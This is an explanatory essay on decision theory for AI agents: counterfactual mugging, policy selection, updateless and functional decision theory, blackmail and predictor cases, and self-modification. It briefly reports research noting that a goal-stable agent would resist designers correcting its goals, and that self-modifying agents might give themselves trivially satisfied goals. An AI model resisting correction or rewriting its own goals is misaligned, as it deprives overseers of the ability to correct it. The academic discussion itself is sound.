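Philosophers also worry about bootstrapping, where people could give themselves a reason to do anything by deciding to do it. Verbeek accepts that decisions can create reasons like this. Broome avoids the problem by saying that someone who has made a decision must either carry it out or give it up. Under Broome's requirement, the mugged agent wouldn't have to pay, because it could give up its plan and keep the money.

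All these accounts depend on the agent having made a plan, as Meacham observes of the proposals by McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman, whose theory of planning Verbeek uses. At best, these accounts would show that an agent should pay if it had heard about Omega before the toss or had adopted a general plan that covered such cases.

### Intending to drink the toxin

Even an agent with advance notice might be unable to make the plan. In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay them $1 million if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check their intention, and the money will be in their account by morning. They keep it even if they don't drink the toxin. The rules forbid hypnosis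 and side arrangements, such as hiring someone to punish them if they don't drink.

Most people would gladly suffer a day's illness for $1 million. But by the afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, and drinking the toxin will only make them ill. They know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how they could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that our intentions depend on our reasons for doing the thing we intend, and that we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us.

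If Kavka is right, an agent that hears about Omega in advance can't just resolve to pay. It knows it will have no reason to pay after tails, so it can't intend to, and it needs something like Nesov's contract. Supporters of resolute choice would reply that it does have a reason, because paying is part of a plan that was worth adopting. On Gauthier's test, the person in Kavka's puzzle should drink the toxin, because with $1 million and a day's illness they are still better off than if they had never formed the plan.

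Verbeek argues that the reasons for making a plan can include considerations that no longer apply when the time comes to act. This would allow someone to form the intention to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle, but it doesn't show that they should drink it. Verbeek's reason for sticking to plans is to avoid last-minute mistakes, and pouring the toxin away doesn't seem to be a mistake.

The toxin puzzle rewards the intention to drink, so someone who had that intention at midnight and changed their mind at noon would keep the million. In the mugging, Omega forecasts what the agent would do, so an agent that intends to pay but would change its mind after tails gets nothing on heads. A very simple program with no intentions could therefore win Omega's prize, as long as it would pay after tails.

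### Paying on both sides of the coin

Much of the case against paying rests on the fact that, after tails, the payers are poorer than the refusers. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma removes this feature. LessWrong credits it to Leong and to another contributor, cousin_it, who thought of it independently. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent can follow any of four policies:

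| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Pay on neither | $0 | $0 |

An agent that would pay on either side of the coin gets $9,900 more than one that always refuses, however the coin lands. We can see this without averaging over the two sides or caring about what would have happened. Leong took the case as a counterexample to the principle that an agent should consider only possibilities that fit what it has learned. An agent that follows this principle refuses on heads and would have refused on tails, so it gets nothing.

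Yet once Omega has made its prediction, refusing is still worth an extra $100. Suppose the coin lands heads. If Omega predicted that the agent would pay on tails, the agent gets $9,900 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. If Omega predicted that the agent would refuse on tails, the agent loses $100 by paying and gets $0 by refusing. The same is true if the coin lands tails, with heads and tails swapped.

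The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In Andreou's version, two bank robbers can each give evidence against the other. If neither does, each serves two years, and if both do, each serves eleven. If only one does, that robber serves one year and the other serves twelve. Whatever the other does, each robber shortens their own sentence by a year by giving evidence, so two selfish robbers each serve eleven years instead of two. In Leong's case, the agent that sees heads and the agent that would have seen tails take the place of the two robbers.

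A follower of causal decision theory will therefore refuse to pay on either side, and say that the agents who got $9,900 were lucky that Omega expected them to pay. Under evidential decision theory, the agent may have a reason to pay. If it thinks it would make the same choice on either side, paying is good evidence that it will receive the $10,000.

One critic used this point to argue that we can learn nothing about the original mugging from the new case. The agent in the new case can pay because it expects to gain in the actual world, but the mugged agent has nothing to gain there once the coin has landed tails. Leong accepted that someone could consistently pay in the new case and refuse in the mugging. He still thought the new case removed the strongest objection to paying, because it showed that an agent can lose money by ignoring what it would have done if the coin had landed the other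 way.

He also suggested having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent couldn't assume it would make the same choice on both sides. Paying on both would then yield $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. The change is probably too small to prevent that assumption, since an agent willing to pay $100 for this reason would surely pay $200. In any case, refusing would still save the agent whatever Omega asked for, so the disagreement would remain.

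### The Binding Principle

In Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's case of Satan's apple, an agent's choices also each look right but lead to a bad result. The first piece is half the apple and is worth ½ to Eve, the second is worth ¼, and so on, so she gains 1 − 1/2ⁿ if she stops after *n* pieces.

| Pieces Eve accepts | Value of the apple eaten | Loss from expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
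| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| The first hundred | Almost 1 | 0 | Almost 1 |
| All of them | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Eve accepts every piece because no single one can get her expelled, so she ends up in the last row. There is no best place to stop, because one more piece would always be slightly better. Even if Eve can bind herself, she has to settle for a good enough number of pieces.

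Meacham generalises Arntzenius and his colleagues' defence of Eve's reasoning into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. The three philosophers confirmed to him that this was what they meant. Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction, because it would otherwise excuse a rule on which agents should choose the best option if they can bind themselves and the worst if they can't. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to theories whose advice depends only on the agent's present beliefs, values and options.

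The principle gives the refuser a good defence in the mugging. An agent that follows evidential decision theory would bind itself to paying if it could before the toss, so its failure to earn the $10,000 wouldn't count against the theory. The defence also covers the transparent boxes and the baseball bets, because an evidential agent that could bind itself would do well in both.

The Binding Principle is less useful to an agent that follows causal decision theory, which gains nothing by binding itself once Omega has made its forecast. If Omega made the forecast early enough, this agent would refuse to pay even if it could bind itself, so the principle can't excuse the result.

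Meacham argues for rejecting the principle by comparing it with the story of Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will wait for him there. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to think he would be safer in the other. If he could choose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, he would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Some philosophers have defended causal decision theory by saying that it has trouble with such cases only when the person has no coin. Meacham replies that a man with an unpredictable coin is in a different situation, and a theory should still give sensible advice to a man without one. Likewise, he argues, it should give sensible advice to agents that can't bind themselves.

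He accepts a weaker principle, on which we can't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But his own rule, to do whatever one would have bound oneself to do, does avoid these results. Under this "cohesive decision theory", an agent ranks policies by the probabilities and values it started with:

value of a policy = the sum, over all outcomes, of (initial probability of the outcome if the agent follows the policy) × (initial value of the outcome).

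The agent then does whatever the best policy prescribes for its present situation. In the mugging, the best policy by this measure is to pay, so the agent pays after tails even if it has never thought about Omega before. Eve may stop after a finite number of pieces.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should rely on its initial beliefs when it has better ones now. He answered that anyone who thinks it reasonable to maximise expected value by their current beliefs has already assumed the standard theory. Leong and his opponent had reached much the same impasse. It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. The first beliefs an agent held seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the ones it ought to have if it had no evidence.

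Meacham's theory also has awkward results. It implies that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar should go there, even though she expects to drink, because the best policy is to go and not drink. Meacham admits that standard decision theory might still be the best overall. His argument removes one excuse for refusing to pay, but an agent that refuses could accept the $4,950 loss as a drawback of a theory that is better in other ways.

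### An extra option or extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two senses in which an agent might be able to bind itself. It might have extra options, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some course of action without any further choices along the way. Or it might have the usual options and enough willpower to always carry out its plans.

Arntzenius and his colleagues must have extra options in mind, because willpower alone wouldn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory. Suppose a strong-willed Eve plans to stop after a hundred pieces. When Satan offers the next piece, taking it is better according to her theory. If she always follows the theory, she will take it, so she could never have carried out her plan. For the same reason, a strong-willed causal agent would still refuse to pay Omega after tails, because it judges that it should keep the $100 and has the willpower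 to act on that judgment.

A designer who writes code has the extra option, because choosing a program settles what the AI will do if the coin lands tails. Neither the designer nor a simple program needs willpower then.

The case is more complicated if the AI thinks about its choices and can override its instructions. Making it very determined to carry out its plans would not be enough if it still judged each act by its effects, because it would have the same problem as the strong-willed Eve. The designer would also have to change how it decides. Meacham notes that we could describe an iron-willed agent as having an extra option, because forming a plan would take it straight to the outcome. Either way, the unbound agent in the mugging had no such will or option before the toss.

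### Loyalty to one's past self

An agent may have a reason to pay that doesn't come from decision theory. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests that people who favour paying should stop claiming that it is the rational choice. They could instead say that the agent is cooperating with its past self. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

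Schmied invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He thinks people can do this, much as they can get up early because they told themselves to the night before. The committed agent pays because it feels loyal to its past self and couldn't live with betraying it. This is close to a duty, although Schmied presents it as a psychological attachment, not a moral obligation.

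He tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a bomb that would burn them to death, and the right box contains a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. Omega, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only because it predicted that they would take the right one. It makes this prediction wrongly once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, recommends taking the left box, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. Schwarz has called the theory's recommendations "insane" in several other cases, including Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

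Schmied's committed agent also takes the left box and dies, but without believing that this is rational. That makes the choice easier to understand, since people sometimes keep their word even when it harms them terribly. But it isn't much easier to accept, because a person who sees the bomb might reasonably think that loyalty to a past self has limits.

Schmied himself doesn't think the proposal works. He believes that we can't avoid metaphysical questions about alternative realities, and that supporters of functional decision theory are closer to the truth. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* that the proposal gives up too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational than concede that we should sometimes force our future selves to be irrational.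 Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments.

The proposal also does little for an agent that has never made the great commitment. If such an agent first hears of it after the coin has landed tails, it has no earlier promise to be loyal to. It could make the commitment on the spot, but including the present game would cost it $100. It would do better to commit only to paying in games it hasn't yet heard about.

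## Can an AI be built to decide so that it needs no separate commitment?

A programmer could turn Meacham's rule, to do whatever one would have bound oneself to do, into a procedure that an AI runs each time it has to choose. Decision theorists call this policy selection. It has four steps:

1. List the policies the agent could follow.
2. Score each policy by its expected utility, using the agent's prior, which is the set of probabilities it held before it observed anything.
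3. Choose the policy with the highest score.
4. Check what the agent has in fact observed, and do what the chosen policy prescribes for it.

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In the mugging we can simply count dollars. An agent that follows ordinary evidential decision theory uses its observation earlier: it updates its probabilities on what it has seen, then scores single acts. Let *o* be the observation, *a* an act and π a policy, and let E[*U* | …] be the expected utility given whatever stands after the bar. The two agents then work as follows:

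- Conditioning agent: find the act *a* with the highest E[*U* | *a*, *o*], and do it.
- Policy-selecting agent: find the policy π with the highest E[*U* | π], and do π(*o*).

In counterfactual mugging, *o* is the news that the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100.

| | Conditioning agent | Policy-selecting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads it uses | 0 | ½ |
| Score for paying | −$100 | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 |
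| Score for refusing | $0 | $0 |
| What it does on tails | Keeps the $100 | Pays |

Both agents know how the coin landed. The policy-selecting agent uses that knowledge to look up its act in step 4, but not to score the policies in step 2. It needs no contract and no code about Omega, so it can pay even when it did not expect the game.

Wei Dai built updateless decision theory on this idea in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His first version used the agent's prior probabilities but scored one act at a time, and he soon noticed that such an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 in that case, its best choice now is also $10, so it may choose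 $10 whichever way the coin lands. Dai fixed this by scoring whole policies, which specify a choice for each result, so the agent chooses $20 either way.

Policy selection doesn't always lead an agent to pay. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, then goes off unless the AI has sent the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

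Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. The researcher can work this out from the code and therefore releases the virus. For a policy-selecting AI, "pay if blackmailed" loses $100 million, while "refuse if blackmailed" loses nothing, because the researcher does not blackmail an AI that would refuse. The policy-selecting AI therefore chooses to refuse.

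Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection does better than conditioning whenever the two disagree. An agent that selects policies can always choose the policy of acting as a conditioning agent would, but a conditioning agent can't always act as a policy-selecting agent would. This is true if we score agents by the prior, as a designer would, though it won't persuade someone who thinks the unbound agent should refuse.

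### What changes along with the choice

To score a policy, an agent must also have a view about what else would be different if it followed that policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates this question from the question of whether to condition on the observation. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds points for the mechanisms behind the variables, so that an agent's decision rule (what it would do on each observation) is separate from the decision it makes. A predictor's forecast can then depend on the rule, even though the decision comes later.

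An agent is updateless, in their terms, if it chooses a decision rule without conditioning on its observation, and updateful if it conditions first and then chooses a decision. Either kind can be evidential, causal or functional. An evidential agent judges a choice by what it is evidence for, and a causal agent by its physical effects. A functional agent judges a choice by what would happen if its code gave that output everywhere the code runs.

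These distinctions produce six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
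| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In their version of the transparent boxes, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and fills the large box if it predicts that the player would take only that box on seeing it full. Updateful players can expect about $11,000, while updateless players can expect $990,010, as much as if they had bound themselves in advance to take one box on seeing the million. In the mugging, the three updateless agents likewise pay and the others refuse, provided that Omega's forecast depends on the agent's decision rule.

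In the twin's dilemma, two agents with identical source code must each cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agents have nothing to observe before choosing, so being updateless makes no difference. A causal agent defects because it treats its twin's move as unaffected by its own. A functional agent cooperates because it takes into account that the same code produces both moves.

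Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, the last row of the table. As MacDermott and colleagues summarize it, an agent chooses how it would like all instances of its decision function to behave. On their analysis, the theory combines updatelessness with a logical notion of causation, but an agent needs only updatelessness to pay in the mugging.

Updatelessness also protects an evidential agent from a trick. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if a letter asked for it. The researcher sends the letter, which explains all this, only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. An evidential AI that has read the letter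 takes paying as proof that there is no scandal, so it pays. But the payment can't prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average (a 99.6 per cent chance of handing over $100 million, plus $0.6 million for the scandal), while refusing costs only the $0.6 million. An updateless evidential AI therefore refuses.

### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't do

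A functional agent needs to know what would happen if its code gave a different output, but nobody has a satisfactory account of how to work that out. Someone could estimate the information a causal agent needs by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording the results. For an evidential agent, they could just observe what similar agents do and how they fare. MacDermott and colleagues could not name an experiment that would, even in principle, provide the information a functional agent needs.

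The difficulty is that logic fixes a program's output on a given input. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that looks for mathematical proofs of statements such as "if I follow this policy, I get this outcome", starting with the best outcome, and follows the first policy for which it finds one. This agent handles the blackmail case well. But suppose someone uses the same search to assess a program that always outputs "low". One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In standard logic a false statement implies everything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the best possible outcome follows. The search may then report that "medium" was the program's best option.

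Schwarz makes the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares in *On Functional Decision Theory*, and adds that probabilities may become incoherent once an agent supposes something mathematically impossible. He wonders why they don't have the agent suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which is at least possible. Updateless evidential decision theory does something close to this. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only on problems that some philosophers consider badly defined. If they are right, the lack of a theory of logical causation is less of an obstacle to building an agent that pays Omega than it first appears.

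### What a causal agent would turn itself into

One participant in the discussion of Nesov's post expected that any agent that refuses to pay would, if it could modify itself, become one that pays. If so, a designer could give an AI causal decision theory and leave the AI to improve it. Soares and Fallenstein show that the AI would improve it only partly.

They imagine a causal agent that will soon be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. The agent rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy will then cooperate too and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, its goals are the same, but a rewrite will change only its own move, so it leaves its code alone. Its copy reasons the same way, and they both defect.

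A causal agent that can rewrite itself will generally become one that always does what would have been best, judged by what it could causally affect when it made the rewrite. The new agent takes account of predictions that people make from its new code, but not of predictions based on copies they took earlier. Suppose it rewrites itself on Monday and Omega tosses the coin on Friday. The agent will pay on tails if Omega scans it on Tuesday, but will refuse if Omega scanned it on Sunday, even though the rewrite came before the toss.

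Anyone with an old copy of the code can take advantage of this. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher with the virus has the AI's original code, and the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal AI won't rewrite itself to refuse, even though the researcher could foresee that rewrite from the original code, because it treats the copy the researcher is studying as a separate agent whose choices it can't affect. It reasons that if the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a refuser will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It would even give up $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. Selecting policies by their physical effects doesn't help here, because the AI also has to treat the copy's choice as its own.

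*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a smaller-scale way to profit from a causal agent. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't choose, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer picks therefore has a 25 per cent chance of holding $3, which makes it worth 75 cents on average. But the seller can predict the choice of at most one box, so at least one must hold $3, and a causal buyer always thinks that one of them is at least 50 per cent likely to be full. It values that box at $1.50 or more, so it buys the box and loses 25 cents on average.

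Advance warning makes matters worse for a causal buyer. If the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, the buyer will pay her 20 cents on Monday to call off the sale, because it foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose more. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't commit itself on Monday. On Soares and Fallenstein's account of self-modification, being able to commit wouldn't help, because the prediction would already have been made and the buyer would bind itself to buy whichever box it thought more likely to be full. A buyer could escape the basic trap by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, though Oesterheld and Conitzer also have versions that deter coin-tossing. A deterministic program can't randomize its choice this way, and a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly.

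A designer who installs a good decision procedure also needs the AI to keep it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that at each step chooses both an act and the policy that will choose its next act. Whether it keeps its policy depends on how it values the future. If it values each future by the goals it will have by then, it does best to give itself a goal that is always satisfied. If it ignores how a rewrite would affect its later acts, it is indifferent to rewriting and may damage itself by accident. If it foresees those effects and judges them by its present goals, it makes only harmless changes. A chess program of this last kind wouldn't replace its goal of winning with one that any result satisfies, because it would then win fewer games.

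Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original goals, in the situations it actually reaches. The proof assumes that rewriting the policy doesn't affect what the agent later observes. That seems to exclude cases where someone reads the agent's code and acts on it, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the causal agent's rewrite before copying. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an AI would keep a line of code that makes it pay Omega. After tails, an AI that judges everything by its future effects would gain $100 by deleting the line. An AI that chooses policies for its rewrites as well as its other acts would keep it, because Omega could foresee the deletion and withhold the $10,000 on heads. Everitt and colleagues point out a drawback of this kind of stability, which is that their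 well-behaved agent will also resist designers who try to correct its goals.

### Can a causal agent take itself for the prediction?

Another approach keeps causal decision theory but has the agent suspect that it is the predictor's simulation, which would give it an ordinary reason to pay Omega. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether such beliefs can always lead a causal agent to the policy that looks best in advance, even when nobody runs a simulation.

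In Newcomb's problem, a player who thinks they are equally likely to be real or simulated expects to gain $499,500 more from taking one box than from taking two. If the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time, we can model it as tossing a coin, filling the opaque box at random on heads and simulating the player on tails. One school of thought holds that finding oneself in the game is no evidence about how the coin landed, and puts the player's chance of being the simulation at a quarter. Another counts how many copies of the player each side of the coin would produce, and puts the chance at a third. Even at a quarter, taking one box is better by about $249,000.

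Cooper and colleagues extend the second method to cases where other parts of the world depend on the agent in more complicated ways. They prove that a causal agent could always settle on the policy that is best in advance, though there may be other policies it could settle on too. The proof needs the dependence to be smooth, so that a slight change in how likely the agent is to do something has only a slight effect on those other parts of the world. It also assumes that a predictor or copy that acts more than once randomises afresh each time.

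Their counterexample shows what can happen without smoothness. A demon predicts whether there is any chance that an agent will drink a bottle of wine, and poisons the wine if there is. The next day, it gives the agent the bottle. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. An agent that drinks with probability *p* above zero expects −100*p*, so the best policy is never to drink.

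Suppose a causal agent expects to follow this policy and abstain. It may be the real agent, in which case the wine is safe and drinking would gain it 1. Or it may be the demon's prediction, in which case its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink, whatever the demon does to the wine. So drinking looks better overall, and the agent can't settle on abstaining.

The result covers every theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give no credence to being in situations that can't arise under its own policy. Second, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must believe that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. Both conditions are hard to reject. A policy-selecting agent abstains from the wine, since abstaining scores 0 and every other policy scores less. Predictors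 that act only once they are sure enough, like the cautious researcher with the virus, may well respond in jumps too, so a designer can't dismiss the wine case as a curiosity.

### Refusing a blackmailer who has already struck

Schwarz wrote his critique after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his main example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal something the victim has done, which would ruin them, unless they make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and nothing like this will happen again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks, "How is that even relevant?" He objects that the blackmail has already happened, so the victim can't choose to avoid it.

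A commenter, James, replied that the answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and a fraction *b* of those who would refuse. If the demand is $1, a policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs $100,000 × *b* on average, so refusing is better only if *b* is below 1 in 100,000. If the demand is $99,000, refusing is better whenever *b* is below 99 per cent. A policy-selecting agent would therefore pay the dollar to any blackmailer it was at all likely to meet, and refuse most large demands.

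Schwarz answered that the theory still requires the victim to accept ruin to save a dollar if the blackmailer is reliable enough. He is right, but the example is probably persuasive partly because we picture an ordinary blackmailer, whom the agent would pay.

Other commenters argued that the victim's situation shouldn't count. One said that if the predictor were perfect, nobody who was going to refuse would ever receive the demand, so the case would contradict itself. If the predictor is good but imperfect, the commenter went on, refusers seldom receive the demand and do better on average. Another suggested that a victim who is about to refuse is probably only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz replied that he had meant imperfect predictors all along and that he was sure he was real. The underlying disagreement was the same as in the mugging case. Schwarz accepted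 that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to test a theory by how well its followers do in each decision problem, however they came to face it.

Schwarz's other main case challenges the logical side of functional decision theory. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have the child. James objected that the father's own existence didn't depend on the choice in the same way, so the two decisions weren't linked. Schwarz replied that the man only needs reason to believe they were. The case isn't a problem for an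 agent that selects policies by their physical effects, since nothing the man does could have changed his father's decision.

Schwarz also advises designers to change what the agent wants. A proud agent that would rather be exposed than give in to blackmail will refuse by ordinary causal reasoning, and one that cares about its twin's sentence as much as its own will cooperate with the twin. Likewise, an AI would pay Omega if it disliked refusing more than losing $100. James complained that this blurs the line between goals and strategies and leaves no standard for judging a decision theory. A designer might not mind, but would have to find a suitable desire for each kind of bargain. Schwarz admits that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but says that such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours. That may be true for people, but MacDermott and colleagues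 expect AI systems to face them often, because other agents can copy or inspect an AI's code.

### A rule for one bargain or a procedure for all of them

A line of code that makes the AI pay Omega on tails covers only that bargain. Its designer must have thought of the bargain, worked out that paying is the better policy and described the situation well enough for the AI to recognise it. The line doesn't help in the case of the researcher with the virus, where the AI needs to refuse. An AI that selects policies can handle both cases, along with others its designer never imagined.

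The designer of that AI must instead foresee how likely various predictors are and how they respond to what the AI would do. Suppose the AI thinks that anyone who makes Omega's speech is equally likely to be Omega or an impostor who secretly gives the $10,000 on heads only to agents that would have refused on tails. Paying then averages $2,450 and refusing averages $2,500, so the AI refuses. It pays only if it thinks the speaker is more than 50.5 per cent likely to be genuine. A mistake in the AI's prior can affect every choice it makes, not just one bargain, as a mistake in a specific commitment would.

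The general procedure also takes far too much computation to run exactly. An AI with ten yes-or-no sensors can make 1,024 different observations, and if it has two possible acts for each, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to score, a number with 309 digits. A practical system could consider only a small selection of them, and its designer would have to make sure the selection included the policies that matter.

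An AI that predicts well can also end up with a bad bargain. Soares and Fallenstein retell a game in which a person and an updateless AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person writes 9, trusting the AI to predict it, and the AI writes 1. A designer who foresaw this game could do better by giving the AI a fixed rule never to write less than 5, if the other player knew about the rule. But if both players try to commit first, they can end up with nothing.

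A designer who installs policy selection still makes a commitment on the AI's behalf, one that covers many bargains at once. A designer who follows causal decision theory has the same reason to install it as to write the line about Omega. In both cases, the designer's choice can earn money only from forecasts that predictors have not yet made.

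## When does binding an AI in advance make things worse?

Whether an AI benefits from being bound to pay Omega depends on which predictors it will meet. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a predictor called No-mega, which is as honest and accurate as Omega but never asks for money. No-mega works out what the agent would have done if Omega had asked for $100, and gives the agent $10,000 only if it would have refused. An AI whose code makes it pay Omega therefore gets nothing, while an unbound AI gets the $10,000.

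Suppose the AI will meet exactly one of the two, No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*. Paying is better only while

4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 0.33. (A commenter who did this sum got 9/29, or about 0.31, because they set the payment at $1,000.) Only the relative chances of the two predictors matter, however unlikely both are. Omega has to be just over twice as likely as No-mega for binding to be worthwhile. If the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting Omega and a one-in-two-million chance of meeting No-mega, the designer should, by a narrow margin, leave it unbound.

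Another reader replied that once Omega has appeared, it is almost certain that Omega exists and still very unlikely that No-mega does. That is true, but it doesn't change the value of a policy fixed earlier. The policy "pay if Omega appears" already covers the case where Omega appears. In a case where Omega never appears, No-mega reads the same policy and withholds $10,000 because of it. That possible loss still counts against the policy after Omega appears, just as the possible $10,000 gain on heads still counts in its favor after the coin lands tails. An agent that drops No-mega from its calculation because Omega has appeared is choosing by its latest beliefs, and an agent that does so consistently will also drop heads and keep its $100.

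One participant gave a better defence of paying by imagining a third predictor, which gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid Omega. If a designer has no reason to think No-mega is more common than this third predictor, the two cancel out and only Omega affects the choice. This seems reasonable for imaginary beings but is less safe for the people and programs an AI might deal with, because some of them may have a reason to prefer one kind of agent. For example, a company looking for an AI to manage its money might well hire only one that refuses to pay out on bets that are already over.

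### A prior that the AI can't outgrow

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a more extreme version of this problem. Suppose an updateless AI, which scores policies by the beliefs it started with, began with a 1 per cent credence that it lives in Lizard World, where it expects lizards to give $1 million to agents that would choose by their latest beliefs. A policy of refusing Omega is worth $10,000 to it, and a policy of paying only about $4,900. The AI therefore refuses Omega on Earth, even after years without seeing a lizard reward anyone.

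The designer can't easily avoid this by giving the AI a narrower prior. To learn which world it is in, an AI has to start with many possibilities, and some of them will be strange. An ordinary learner soon gives the strange ones almost no weight, but an updateless agent may still choose as if they might be true, even after discovering that they are false.

Demski also imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week, provided the agent would have paid that week after tails. Judged by the agent's prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. If the coin was fair, the agent's designer might accept this. But if the designer was wrong about the coin or about Omega, the AI will keep losing $5,200 a year for as long as it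 runs, whatever it learns.

Demski considers requiring the agent to eventually act as though it had updated on each old fact. It would then stop paying for last year's toss but could still pay for a new one. He imagines a critic objecting that an updateless agent gives up money in its own situation only when its prior gives it a good reason, so the requirement makes it ignore good reasons. Demski replies that a reason in the prior may not be a good one. Suppose we build an AI to act on human beliefs, but we can't tell which of two sets of probabilities describes those beliefs better. If the AI can find out, we would want it to switch to the better set instead of compromising between the two. Demski doesn't claim that every rational agent must meet the requirement, and he leaves open which priors would let an updateless agent learn this way.

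### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

The prior is even harder to choose when the AI is uncertain about something it could work out. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi, with even for tails and odd for heads. In this version, called logical counterfactual mugging, Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100.

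When the digit is odd, Omega has to forecast what the agent would do in a situation that is mathematically impossible. Nesov suggests that Omega could find the part of the agent's code that calculates the digit, replace its result with the opposite answer, and run the rest.

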